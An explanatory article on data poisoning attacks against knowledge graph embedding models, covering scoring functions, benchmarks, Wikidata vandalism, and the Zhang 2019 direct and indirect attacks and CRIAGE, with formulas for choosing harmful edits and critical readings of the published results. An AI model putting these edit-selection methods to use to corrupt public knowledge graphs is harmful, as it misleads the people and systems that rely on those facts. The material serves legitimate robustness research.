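# Data poisoning of knowledge graph embedding models for link prediction

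## Knowledge graph embeddings and how they can be poisoned

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Subjects and objects are entities, which can be anything with an identifier, such as a person, place, company or gene. Search engines, question-answering systems and recommender systems use knowledge graphs, the largest of which hold billions of facts. A knowledge graph embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and relation in the graph and uses these vectors to predict missing facts. Because the model learns from the stored triples, a data poisoning attacker can change its predictions by altering a few of them before training.

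### Triples and missing links

Real knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Freebase, a public graph heavily used in research, more than 70% of people had no recorded place of birth and more than 99% had no recorded ethnicity. Link prediction is the task of inferring missing facts from those already in the graph. Given (subject, relation, ?) or (?, relation, object), the model ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing entity.

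A graph of eight triples is enough to show the idea:

- (Ana, works for, Acme)
- (Ana, lives in, Lisbon)
- (Acme, based in, Lisbon)
- (Ben, works for, Acme)
- (Ben, friend of, Carla)
- (Carla, works for, Borealis)
- (Carla, lives in, Oslo)
- (Borealis, based in, Oslo)

The graph does not record where Ben lives. A human reader would guess Lisbon, because Ben's employer is based there and a colleague lives there, with Oslo as a second guess because of Carla. A good embedding model should also rank Lisbon first and Oslo second for (Ben, lives in, ?), with Acme and Borealis far down the list. The model has to learn the rule about employers and homes through its vectors, since nobody writes it in, and only a handful of triples here support that rule.

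### How the models score a triple

Every embedding model has a scoring function f(s, r, o), which combines the vectors of subject, relation and object into one number. In the convention used here, a higher number means a more plausible triple. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed one of the simplest in 2013. Their model, TransE, treats a relation as a shift in space: start at the subject, add the relation's vector, and you should land near the object. The score is the negative of the distance by which you miss:

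f(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

In an example with two-number vectors (models in practice often use 100 or 200 numbers), Ben is (1, 2), "lives in" is (2, 1), Lisbon is (3, 2) and Oslo is (0, −1). Ben plus "lives in" gives (3, 3). Lisbon is one unit from that point, so it scores −1. Oslo differs by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other, a distance of 5, so it scores −5. The model therefore ranks Lisbon above Oslo as the place where Ben lives.

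DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the product of the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results:

f(s, r, o) = Σ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

With the same vectors, DistMult gives Lisbon a score of 1·2·3 + 2·1·2 = 10 and Oslo a score of 1·2·0 + 2·1·(−1) = −2. (A trained DistMult model would have learned different vectors, but these work for both examples.) Swapping Ben and Lisbon doesn't change the score, so DistMult rates "Lisbon lives in Ben" as just as plausible as "Ben lives in Lisbon". Some attacks exploit this symmetry. TransE gives the swapped triple about −4.1, well below the −1 it gives the correct one.

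ComplEx repairs the symmetry by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its score is

f(s, r, o) = Re(Σ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ)

where the bar flips the sign of the object's imaginary part and Re keeps only the real part of the sum. One coordinate shows the effect. If Ben is 1, "lives in" is i and Lisbon is i, then (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) scores 1·i·(−i) = 1, while (Lisbon, lives in, Ben) scores i·i·1 = −1.

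Two other models, RESCAL and ConvE, recur in the literature on attacks. RESCAL, an older relative of DistMult, represents each relation with a full matrix instead of a vector. Bordes and colleagues counted 87.8 million parameters for it on one benchmark, compared with 0.81 million for TransE. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) introduced ConvE, which reshapes the subject and relation vectors into small grids, stacks them, runs image-style convolution filters over the stack, and compares the output with the object's vector.

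*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) sorts these scoring functions into two families. TransE is additive because it scores by a translation between vectors. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE are multiplicative. Some attacks work well on only one family.

### Training and ranking

A knowledge graph contains only triples that someone believed to be true, so training also needs false ones. The training program usually makes these by corrupting true triples, which means replacing the entity on one side with another. For example, it can turn (Ana, works for, Acme) into (Ana, works for, Oslo) or (Lisbon, works for, Acme). These synthetic negatives are sometimes wrong. Corrupting (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) can produce (Ben, lives in, Lisbon), which may well be true but missing from the graph.

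Training then adjusts the vectors until true triples score above their corrupted partners. For TransE, each pair contributes the loss

max(0, γ + d − d′)

where d is the distance for the true triple, d′ the distance for the corrupted one, and γ a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose γ is 1, d is 1 and d′ is 5. The sum is −3, the loss is zero, and nothing moves. If the corrupted triple lay at distance 1.5, the loss would be 0.5, and the next step would pull the true triple's vectors together and push the false one's apart. Bordes and colleagues also fix the length of every entity vector at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the loss just by inflating the vectors. The toy vectors above ignore that constraint.

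Each entity has a single vector for all its triples. Ben's vector has to fit his triples with both Acme and Carla, and every training step on a triple about Ben shifts the score of every other triple about him, including those not in the graph. In *When Confidence Turns Against You* (2026), Memariani, Sharma and colleagues say this sharing is how one poisoned triple alters predictions about other facts. The training program cannot distinguish a planted triple from a genuine one, so it raises the score of both.

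To measure how well a model predicts, evaluators hold back some triples as a test set. For each test triple they remove the object, score every entity in its place, sort the scores and note the position of the correct answer. They then do the same for the subject. A complication arises when a question has several right answers. If Ana has homes in Lisbon and Oslo, and the test expects Lisbon, a model that puts Oslo first has made no mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed filtered ranking, which strikes all other known facts from the list before counting:

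filtered rank = 1 + the number of entities e with f(s, r, e) > f(s, r, o) and (s, r, e) not in the graph

"The graph" here includes the training, validation and test triples. Two summaries of the ranks are now standard. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1/rank over the test set, and Hits@k is the share of test triples ranked in the top k. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53, a Hits@1 of one third and a Hits@10 of 1. If the third rank changes from 10 to 1,000, the mean rank rises from 4.3 to 334, while MRR falls only to 0.50. Rossi and colleagues say researchers have moved from the mean rank to MRR because the mean rank is so sensitive to outliers.

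MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. Many experiments start with target triples at rank 1, and a fall to rank 2 halves a target's contribution to MRR. An MRR of 0.5 after an attack could therefore mean that every target fell to rank 2, or that half stayed at rank 1 and the other half fell far down the list. Hits@1 distinguishes the two cases, since it would be 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

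### The benchmark graphs

Nearly all of this research uses small extracts from larger graphs. FB15k comes from Freebase and holds many facts about films, actors, awards and sports. WN18 comes from WordNet, a lexical database that links word senses by relations such as "is a kind of". Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on both, and for some years they were the standard benchmarks.

Both FB15k and WN18 turned out to leak test answers into the training set. Toutanova and Chen noticed in 2015 that many test triples were inversions of training triples. For example, the test set would contain (s, hyponym, o) when the training set already contained (o, hypernym, s). Dettmers and colleagues wrote a simple program that did little more than look up such inversions, and it matched the best published models on both datasets. A high score on either dataset was therefore weak evidence that a model could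 infer anything. Toutanova and Chen had already removed the inverse relations from FB15k to make FB15k-237. Dettmers and colleagues did the same for WN18 to make WN18RR, and advised against any further use of the originals. The leak would also distort attack experiments, because when the inverse of a target triple is in the training set, deleting that inverse alone may remove most of the evidence for the target.

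YAGO3-10, the largest of the five, is a subset of the YAGO3 graph containing only entities with at least ten relations each. Most of its triples describe attributes of people, such as citizenship, gender and profession.

| Benchmark | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Training triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 | 32.3 |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 | 3.5 |
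| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 18.7 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 2.1 |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,182 | 37 | 1,079,040 | 8.8 |

The last column matters for poisoning because a model that learns about an entity from two triples has less other evidence to limit the effect of an attack than one that learns from nineteen.

### What an attacker can do

A test-time attack changes the input to a trained model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. This is difficult in link prediction because a query such as (Ben, lives in, ?) consists of two identifiers, which can't be altered slightly the way pixels can. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the training triples. After the owner retrains the model on the changed graph, it gives worse answers to ordinary queries.

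An edit can delete, add or replace a triple. Deleting (Ben, works for, Acme) removes the evidence for Lisbon and leaves only Ben's friend in Oslo as evidence. Adding (Ben, works for, Borealis) keeps the old evidence but adds conflicting evidence. Replacing Acme with Borealis in the original triple removes the old evidence, adds the conflicting evidence and keeps the size of the graph constant. Memariani and colleagues use replacements and do not allow the attacker to introduce entities or relations that are not already in the graph.

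An attacker may want to lower the rank of a true link, which is degradation, or raise the rank of a false one, which is promotion. The two goals overlap because raising one link can push another down. If (Ben, lives in, Oslo) climbs above (Ben, lives in, Lisbon), Lisbon loses a place even if its own score has not changed. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, base their method on such false competitors, or decoy triples. In their fraud detection example, a model links a man named Karl to a known mobster, and an attacker adds triples that tie Karl to an unsuspicious person so that the model no longer predicts the true link.

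The most direct way to promote a decoy would be to add it to the training graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues rule this out because filtered ranking would then treat the decoy as a known fact and remove it from the list. This restriction comes from the test protocol, and a real attacker who wants a falsehood in the graph can simply add it. The indirect attacks in the literature matter most where adding the falsehood directly would attract attention.

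Papers differ widely in how many edits they allow an attacker. In the instance-attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues allow one edit per target triple, and only in the target's neighbourhood (the triples that share its subject or object). Memariani and colleagues, who attack a model's overall accuracy rather than particular triples, change 2%, 4% or 6% of all training triples. On FB15k-237, 2% is about 5,400 triples, so results under one of these limits are little evidence of how well an attack would work under the other.

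Attackers also differ in what they know. Those with white-box access have the victim model's parameters, including the learned vectors, and can compute how a change affects a triple's score. Those with black-box access lack the parameters and must work from the graph or from the output the model gives its users. Memariani and colleagues consider white-box access unrealistic in most deployments and study an attacker who sees only plausibility scores, as a public prediction service might return them. In the paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues defend the white-box setting as the way to analyze vulnerability reliably, because a defender would like to know the worst case. The two settings may also differ less than they seem to, since an attacker can train a substitute model on the training graph if it is public, and study that model instead. Memariani and colleagues ran their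 own experiments on such a substitute.

### The standard test of an attack

Most experiments on targeted attacks follow the procedure that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe. The experimenters train a model on the clean graph and randomly choose 100 target triples from the test triples that it ranks first. They use the attack to choose edits, apply those edits to the graph, and train a new model from scratch with the same settings. They measure the attack's effect as the fall in MRR and Hits@1 on the target triples between the clean model and the retrained one.

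Since every target starts at rank 1, the clean MRR is 1.00 and can only fall, so attacks must be compared with a random baseline. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one triple per target at random from anywhere in FB15k-237, at most 100 triples out of 272,115, the MRR of DistMult's targets still fell to 0.68. So few scattered deletions are unlikely to have caused such a large drop. It more probably comes from how the targets were selected, because some triples ranked first in one training run by chance and rank second or third in a new run. On WN18RR, the same procedure left the MRR at 0.97. A reported 35% reduction may therefore reflect almost no effect of the attack on FB15k-237, but would reflect a real effect on WN18RR.

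The number of targets can also be small. TransE ranked only 15 test triples of WN18RR first, compared with 1,109 for DistMult, so the percentages for TransE on that graph are based on just 15 cases.

### Who can edit a real graph

To poison a model outside the laboratory, an attacker needs a way to alter its training data, and many large graphs provide one. Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's public knowledge graph, lets people edit without registering, and its contents are used by Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) report that it receives about ten edits per second, too many for volunteers to inspect individually. They describe a 2017 case in which a vandal changed the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. Wikimedia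 Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, records another incident in which "Russia" was changed to "mainkra" in thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles. Editors reverted the change in less than an hour, but many readers saw it because the pages refreshed slowly. Since 2019, Wikidata has allowed only established accounts to edit its most heavily used items, but the great majority of items remain open.

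Trokhymovych and colleagues also broke down nearly five million edits from 2021 to 2023 by type. Editors had reverted 11% of those that inserted information, 29% of those that changed it and 35% of those that removed it. These rates are inflated because the sample keeps all reverted edits that passed its filters but only some of the others. Their order is more informative, and it suggests that an added falsehood is more likely to survive than a deletion. However, part of the difference must come from the large number of honest additions, and a low revert rate can reflect either good edits or poor detection.

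Automatic filters help the volunteers. ORES, the system in use when Trokhymovych and colleagues wrote, relies mainly on data about the editor and the revision. To catch 99% of the vandalism in their test data, patrollers would have to review 55% of all edits with ORES and 29% with the new language-model-based detector. Both figures concern vandalism that people notice. The new detector learns from edits that someone reverted, so a plausible false triple that nobody questioned enters its training data as an example of a good edit. The developers also acknowledge that publishing the code and data could help bad actors design edits that evade detection.

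None of this shows that anyone has poisoned an embedding model through Wikidata. The vandals in both incidents wanted people to see the false fact, whereas a poisoner would prefer that no one noticed it and needs the false triple to stay in the graph only until the next retraining. Memariani and colleagues describe the vulnerable setting as a graph that accepts outside contributions and feeds a periodically retrained model.

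### Two search problems

An attacker with access to the graph still has to work out which triples to change. The attacker can measure an edit's effect exactly by making the edit, retraining the model and checking the target's rank. Dettmers and colleagues timed one training pass of a convolutional model over FB15k at 45 seconds on a high-end 2017 graphics card. At that speed, retraining for 100 passes, as Memariani and colleagues did for their substitute model, would take 75 minutes. Testing a thousand candidate deletions for a single target triple would then take 52 days.

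Deletions are easier to search than additions, because the attacker can only delete triples that exist. In their paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that FB15k-237 has at most thousands of candidate deletions per target. An addition can join the target's subject or object to any entity by any relation. In the eight-triple graph above, that gives Ben 7 × 4 = 28 possible outgoing triples, counting the two that exist. In FB15k-237 it gives each entity 14,541 × 237, or about 3.4 million, and trying them all at 75 minutes each would take about 490 years. With a budget of two additions, there are about six trillion combinations.

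Methods from neighbouring fields are hard to apply to knowledge graphs. Attacks on ordinary graphs, which have a single kind of link, often compute a gradient for every possible link, treating the graph as a full table of zeros and ones. For FB15k-237, that table would have 50 billion cells. Attackers of embedding models therefore need a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. Many use an influence score, an estimate of how much the target's score would change if a given triple were removed from the training data. They also need a way to discard most candidate additions without scoring them. The crudest way is random sampling, and its success depends on how many candidates the attacker has the compute to draw.

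## The first direct and indirect attacks: shifting an entity's embedding

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, proposed the first method that avoids both search problems. Memariani and colleagues call it the first poisoning method designed for embedding models. Instead of retraining the model, the attacker calculates which direction an entity's vector would have to move to make the target triple less plausible, then looks for edits that would push it that way. This requires white-box access because the calculation starts from the learned vectors.

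### Choosing a direction and scoring the edits

The score of a target triple (s, r, o) depends on the vectors of s, r and o. Zhang and colleagues do not try to shift the relation's vector because a relation occurs in far more triples than an entity does, and each of those triples helps to hold the vector in place. On FB15k, an average relation has 359 training triples, while an average entity has about 65. On WN18 the figures are 7,858 and about 7. Six added triples would nearly double the training data on an average WN18 entity but add less than 0.1% to that on an average relation.

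The attack therefore moves s (or o, by the same steps). The fastest way to lower the target's score is to move s against the gradient, which is the direction in which a small movement of s raises the score most:

δ = −ε · ∂f(s, r, o)/∂s

Here δ is the desired shift and ε is a step size that the attacker chooses. The next step is to rank the possible edits by how much each would help. For the deletion of an existing triple (s, rᵢ, oᵢ), the benefit score is

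η⁻ = f(s, rᵢ, oᵢ) − λ₁ f(s + δ, rᵢ, oᵢ)

The first term favours triples that the model rates as plausible. Training pushes up the scores of the triples in the graph, so a triple that fits well has probably done much to put s where it is. The second term protects triples that would still fit well after the shift, since those pull s the way the attacker wants. For the addition of a new triple (s, rⱼ, oⱼ), the benefit score is

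η⁺ = λ₂ f(s + δ, rⱼ, oⱼ) − λ₃ f(s, rⱼ, oⱼ)

A good triple to add fits badly now but would fit well after the shift, so training has to move s to accommodate it. If the weights λ are all 1, the two scores are exact opposites, and the best triple to add would be the worst one to delete.

The attacker makes the M highest-scoring edits for each target, where M is the edit budget. For additions, Zhang and colleagues score only a random sample of the relation–object pairs.

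### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a TransE model has learned s = (0, 0), r = (1, 0) and o = (1, 0). Then s + r equals o, so the target triple gets the highest possible score, 0. A competing object o′ at (1, 1) is one unit away from s + r and scores −1.

The gradient is undefined at a perfect fit because moving in any direction lowers the score equally, but real training leaves small errors. If o lay slightly lower, at (1, −0.1), the formula would give a δ that points straight up, so this example uses δ = (0, 1).

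Now let a second relation q have the vector (−1, 0), and let two entities have the vectors a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 0). The shift would raise the score of (s, q, a) from −1 to 0. With all weights at 1, its η⁺ is 0 − (−1) = 1, which makes it a good addition. The shift would lower the score of (s, q, b) from 0 to −1, so its η⁺ is −1. If (s, q, b) is already in the graph, it helps to keep s at the origin, and its η⁻ of 1 makes it a good deletion.

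Once the attacker adds (s, q, a), training pulls s towards (0, 1), where the new triple would fit perfectly, while the old triples pull it back towards (0, 0). As a rough model, suppose s settles at the average of the positions that best fit its triples. With two old triples and three added ones of this kind, s would settle at (0, 0.6). Then s + r is (1, 0.6), which is 0.6 from o and 0.4 from o′. The target scores −0.6 and the rival −0.4, so the rival outranks it. An entity with 30 old triples would need more than 30 additions to pass the halfway point. This is one reason to expect the attack to be less effective on dense graphs.

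The example also shows a weakness in the formula for δ, which includes the target's score but not its competitors' scores, even though link prediction depends on rank. If s had moved down to (0, −0.6), the target's score would still have fallen to −0.6, but the rival's would have fallen to −1.6 and the ranking would not have changed.

### Attacking through a neighbour

Anyone who checks a suspicious prediction will probably look first at the triples that involve its subject and object. Zhang and colleagues therefore also designed an indirect attack, which edits the triples of another entity (a proxy) and relies on training to pass the effect along. In the eight-triple graph of the previous section, an attacker who wants to degrade (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) could add (Acme, based in, Oslo). That triple mentions neither Ben nor Lisbon, but it shifts Acme's vector, which affects Ben's through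 (Ben, works for, Acme).

The proxy can be any number of steps, K, from the targeted entity. The attacker lists the paths of K steps, computes δ for the targeted entity, and then works outwards along each path to find how each next entity should move. For the first neighbour n, reached by relation p, the shift to aim for is the one that maximises

f(s + δ, p, n + shift) − f(s, p, n + shift)

among all shifts of length ε. In other words, n should move to where the triple (s, p, n) would fit the new position of s better than the old one. In TransE, if s + p lands exactly on n, the answer is simple: n should move by δ as well. Having reached the proxy, the attacker scores edits to its triples with η⁻ or η⁺ as before.

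The effect weakens on the way. If Ben has two triples, a shift in Acme's vector matters a good deal to him, but if he had 50 it would hardly matter. The method therefore subtracts a dilution penalty from each edit's benefit score:

λ · log(average number of triples per entity on the path + largest such number)

The largest number is there because a single well-connected entity can block a path whose other entities are easy to move.

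The argument for stealth is that a defender would have to check every entity within K steps of the target, and the number of such entities grows exponentially with K. Even a defender who found the planted triples would not know which prediction they were meant to change.

### The 2019 experiments

Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 100 test triples as targets from each of two graphs, FB15k and WN18. They attacked TransE, RESCAL and TransR, a variant of TransE that first projects the entity vectors into a space specific to the relation. All vectors had 50 dimensions. They made the edits for all 100 targets at once and compared each attack with random edits of the same kind. The clean MRRs are low because the targets did not have to start at rank 1, as they do in the later standard test.

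In the table, each pair of figures is the targets' MRR after random edits and after the attack.

| | Clean MRR | Direct deletion | Direct addition | Indirect deletion | Indirect addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FB15k: edits per target** | – | 4 | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
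| RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| **WN18: edits per target** | – | 1 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.32 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.34 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.39 |

On WN18, directly deleting a single triple per target cut TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11 and its Hits@10 from 0.70 to 0.26, while a random deletion left them at 0.36 and 0.71. RESCAL's MRR fell almost to zero. On FB15k, four deletions per target reduced MRR by only about a quarter to a third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of triples per entity, which is consistent with the two-dimensional example. They also found that each further edit did less damage than the ones before it.

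Direct addition was weaker even though it used more edits. With eight additions per target on FB15k, it was no better than random additions at lowering TransE's MRR, though it lowered Hits@10 slightly more (to 0.42, compared with 0.46 for random additions).

The indirect results are harder to interpret. Five random deletions among the neighbours' triples raised TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44. Random deletions are unlikely to improve a model, so the rise is probably noise from retraining, and several of the indirect attacks changed the MRR by less than 0.05. Still, the indirect attack produced a lower MRR than its random baseline in all 12 comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

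The experiments used only K = 1, so every proxy was an immediate neighbour of the targeted entity. They therefore did not test longer paths or the effect of the dilution penalty. With K = 1, only the targeted entity can dilute the effect, and it has the same number of triples whichever neighbour the attacker edits, so the penalty could not have changed the choice of edits.

The experiments also did not test stealth, since Zhang and colleagues ran no detector. Anyone who looked at a WN18 entity that had seven triples would notice six additions, although they describe the direct budgets as low enough to go unnoticed. The indirect attack avoids the target's own triples but needs many more edits. For 100 targets on FB15k, it adds as many as 6,000 triples, or 1.2% of the training graph, compared with 800 for the direct attack.

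Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, object that earlier attacks ignored the risk of exposure. They measure the risk of adding a triple as 1 minus its plausibility according to the clean model. Direct addition is risky by this measure because η⁺ is higher for triples that look implausible before the attack. They leave out deletions because studies of ordinary graphs found removed data very easy to detect. If that also holds for knowledge graphs, the most damaging of the four attacks would be easy to detect. The high revert rate for removals on Wikidata is consistent with this.

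All four attacks are fast. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing the edits for one target took on average 0.13 seconds for direct deletion, 3.36 for direct addition, 1.22 for indirect deletion and 14.04 for indirect addition. Even the slowest would handle 100 targets in under 25 minutes, about a third of the previous section's estimate for retraining a model once.

Zhang and colleagues define the method for promotion as well as degradation. To promote a false link, the attacker would reverse the sign of δ and move s towards a higher score. The paper concludes that the attacks can manipulate the plausibility of arbitrary facts, but all its experiments test degradation, so they don't support this claim for promotion. Promotion may well be harder. In TransE, a true link loses plausibility when s moves away in almost any direction, but a false link gets a high score only if s + r ends up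 close to one particular point.

### Retests in 2021 and 2025

In their 2021 instance-attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran direct deletion and direct addition as baselines for their own attacks. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version, which considers triples around the object as well as the subject. They followed the standard test, with one edit per target, but used WN18RR and FB15k-237 instead of the older graphs. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the same two baselines on the same graphs in *LLMAtKGE*, a paper about choosing edits with a large language model. The pairs again give MRR after random edits and after the attack. In the 2021 columns, the random edits are drawn from the target's neighbourhood.

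| | Deletion, 2021 | Deletion, 2025 | Addition, 2021 | Addition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| ConvE | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| TransE | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | |
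| DistMult | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| ComplEx | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| ConvE | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| TransE | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.73 |

Direct deletion still works on TransE. The largest gap, 0.54 against 0.82 on WN18RR, comes from only 15 targets, but direct deletion also beats random deletion on FB15k-237 in both years. On DistMult and ComplEx, it hardly beats random deletion on WN18RR and has a modest lead on FB15k-237. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the attack is effective only on additive models, and suggest that a benefit score built from a difference may suit additive models better. ConvE does not fit that conclusion well, because it is a multiplicative model and direct deletion still beat random deletion on WN18RR by 0.11 in 2021 and by 0.15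 in 2025.

The algebra of DistMult suggests a more specific cause. DistMult's score is linear in s, so with λ₁ = 1 the deletion score reduces to

η⁻ = ε · Σ (r · o)(rᵢ · oᵢ)

where the products and the sum run over the coordinates. This number grows with the length of the candidate's vectors, so a triple with long vectors can come out on top even if it has little to do with the target. In TransE, by contrast, a shift of length ε cannot change any distance by more than ε, and long vectors bring no such advantage. ConvE's network of filters makes its score non-linear in s, so the formula does not carry over to it.

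RESCAL does not fit this account so easily. Its score is also linear in s, yet it suffered the most damage of any model in 2019, possibly because the attack deleted the inverses of target triples, which WN18 still contained. It is unclear whether the attack could select these inverses. The formal definition of the candidates covers only triples with s as subject, which would exclude them, but the accompanying text includes all triples that involve s. None of the retests repeated the deletions on WN18.

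Direct addition with a single edit is close to useless in both retests. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the random sampling of candidates. The 2019 paper does not report what share it sampled, so they tried 5% and 20% and kept the better result. The benefit score itself is a more likely cause than sampling. In their results, the larger sample clearly helped only for TransE on WN18RR, where there were 15 targets. On FB15k-237, even 5% of the possible additions around one entity is about 170,000 triples, and the best of these should score nearly as well as the best of all.

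In their other 2021 paper, on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave direct addition a slightly better test. They attacked every test triple that the model had ranked in the top ten, more than a thousand per model on WN18RR, and made additions on both the subject and the object side. ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR fell from 0.89 to 0.76, compared with 0.84 for random additions in the neighbourhood. On WN18, TransE's MRR fell from 0.65 to 0.43, compared with 0.46 for random additions. The chosen additions usually did more damage than random ones, but most of the gaps in MRR were only a few hundredths.

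## CRIAGE: estimating an edit's effect without retraining

The direct attack chooses a direction for an entity's vector to move and looks for edits that push it that way. It doesn't estimate how far an edit would move the vector, which depends on how strongly the entity's other triples constrain it. In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) proposed a method that estimates this distance, called CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits). Like the direct attack, which came out the same year, it requires white-box access.

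CRIAGE makes one edit per target triple (s, r, o). The edited triple (s′, r′, o) must have the same object as the target. In the eight-triple graph, an attacker who wants to degrade (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) could use CRIAGE to delete (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) or (Acme, based in, Lisbon), but not (Ben, works for, Acme). The paper's appendix derives formulas for edits that share the target's subject, but the experiments do not test them.

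### Deriving the estimate

CRIAGE applies to models whose score is a product of two vectors:

f(s, r, o) = z · o

Here z combines the subject and the relation. In DistMult, z is the element-wise product of s and r, and in ConvE it is the output of the convolutional network. The vector z′ combines the subject and relation of the edited triple in the same way.

The derivation assumes that only o moves when the model learns from the edited graph. The edited triple contains o and acts on it directly, while its effect on s and r is indirect and probably small. Including s and r would also require third derivatives of the loss, which take too much compute. If ō is the object's vector after retraining, then

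change in score = z · (ō − o)

The remaining problem is to find ō − o without retraining. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, both before and after the edit.

Suppose the edit is an addition. The model gives the new triple a probability φ = σ(z′ · o), where the logistic function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The triple adds −log φ to the loss. (The paper prints its loss without the minus sign, but the derivation assumes one.) The gradient of this term with respect to o is −(1 − φ)z′. Training moves against the gradient, so the new triple pulls o in the direction of z′, more strongly when φ is low.

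The old triples resist the pull. Their combined gradient is zero at o, and if o moves a short distance, it grows by about H times that distance. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the coordinates of o. The new triple adds some resistance of its own, φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ, because its pull changes as o moves. (z′z′ᵀ is the table of products of every pair of coordinates in z′.) After retraining, pull and resistance cancel:

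0 ≈ −(1 − φ)z′ + (H + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)(ō − o)

Solving for the shift gives

ō − o ≈ (1 − φ)(H + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹z′

and the product of this shift with z is the estimated change in the target's score. The estimate is first-order, which means that it treats the gradient as a straight line near o.

For a one-dimensional example, let z = 2, H = 4, z′ = −1 and φ = 0.1. The pull is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and the resistance is 4 + 0.09 = 4.09, so o shifts by −0.9/4.09 ≈ −0.22. The target's score changes by 2 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.44. These values imply that o started at about 2.2, so the score falls from about 4.39 to 3.95. If the loss from the old triples is exactly quadratic, the exact solution also gives a change of −0.44. If the old triples provided ten times as much resistance (H = 40), the same addition would lower the score by only 0.045.

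For a deletion, Pezeshkpour and colleagues reverse only the sign of the result. Strictly, deleting a triple also removes its contribution to H, so the term with φ(1 − φ) should be subtracted from H. The difference is small when H is large, but it could matter for an entity with few triples.

### Searching for an addition

An attacker can score every possible deletion with this formula, but on YAGO3-10 each target has about 4.5 million possible additions.

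CRIAGE avoids scoring candidate triples individually. For a given target, z, o and H are fixed, so the estimate depends on the new triple only through z′. The attacker can treat z′ as a free vector and use gradient steps to find values that lower the target's score as much as possible. The attacker then needs to convert this vector into an actual subject and relation to write into the graph.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained an inverter network for this last step. Its first half is the victim model's own calculation of z from a subject and a relation, which stays fixed. The second half learns to recover the subject and the relation from z. On pairs from the test triples, it recovered both correctly in these percentages of cases:

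| | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| YAGO3-10 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

These figures probably overstate how well the inverter works in an attack, because they come from vectors that belong to real pairs, and the optimised z′ need not be near any real pair. In the one-dimensional example, the estimated change is −0.44 at z′ = −1 and about −5 at z′ = −10, and it falls without limit as z′ becomes more negative. An unconstrained search can therefore go far beyond any vector that the graph's entities and relations can produce. The inverter will still return a subject and relation, but their effect may be much smaller than the estimate for z′.

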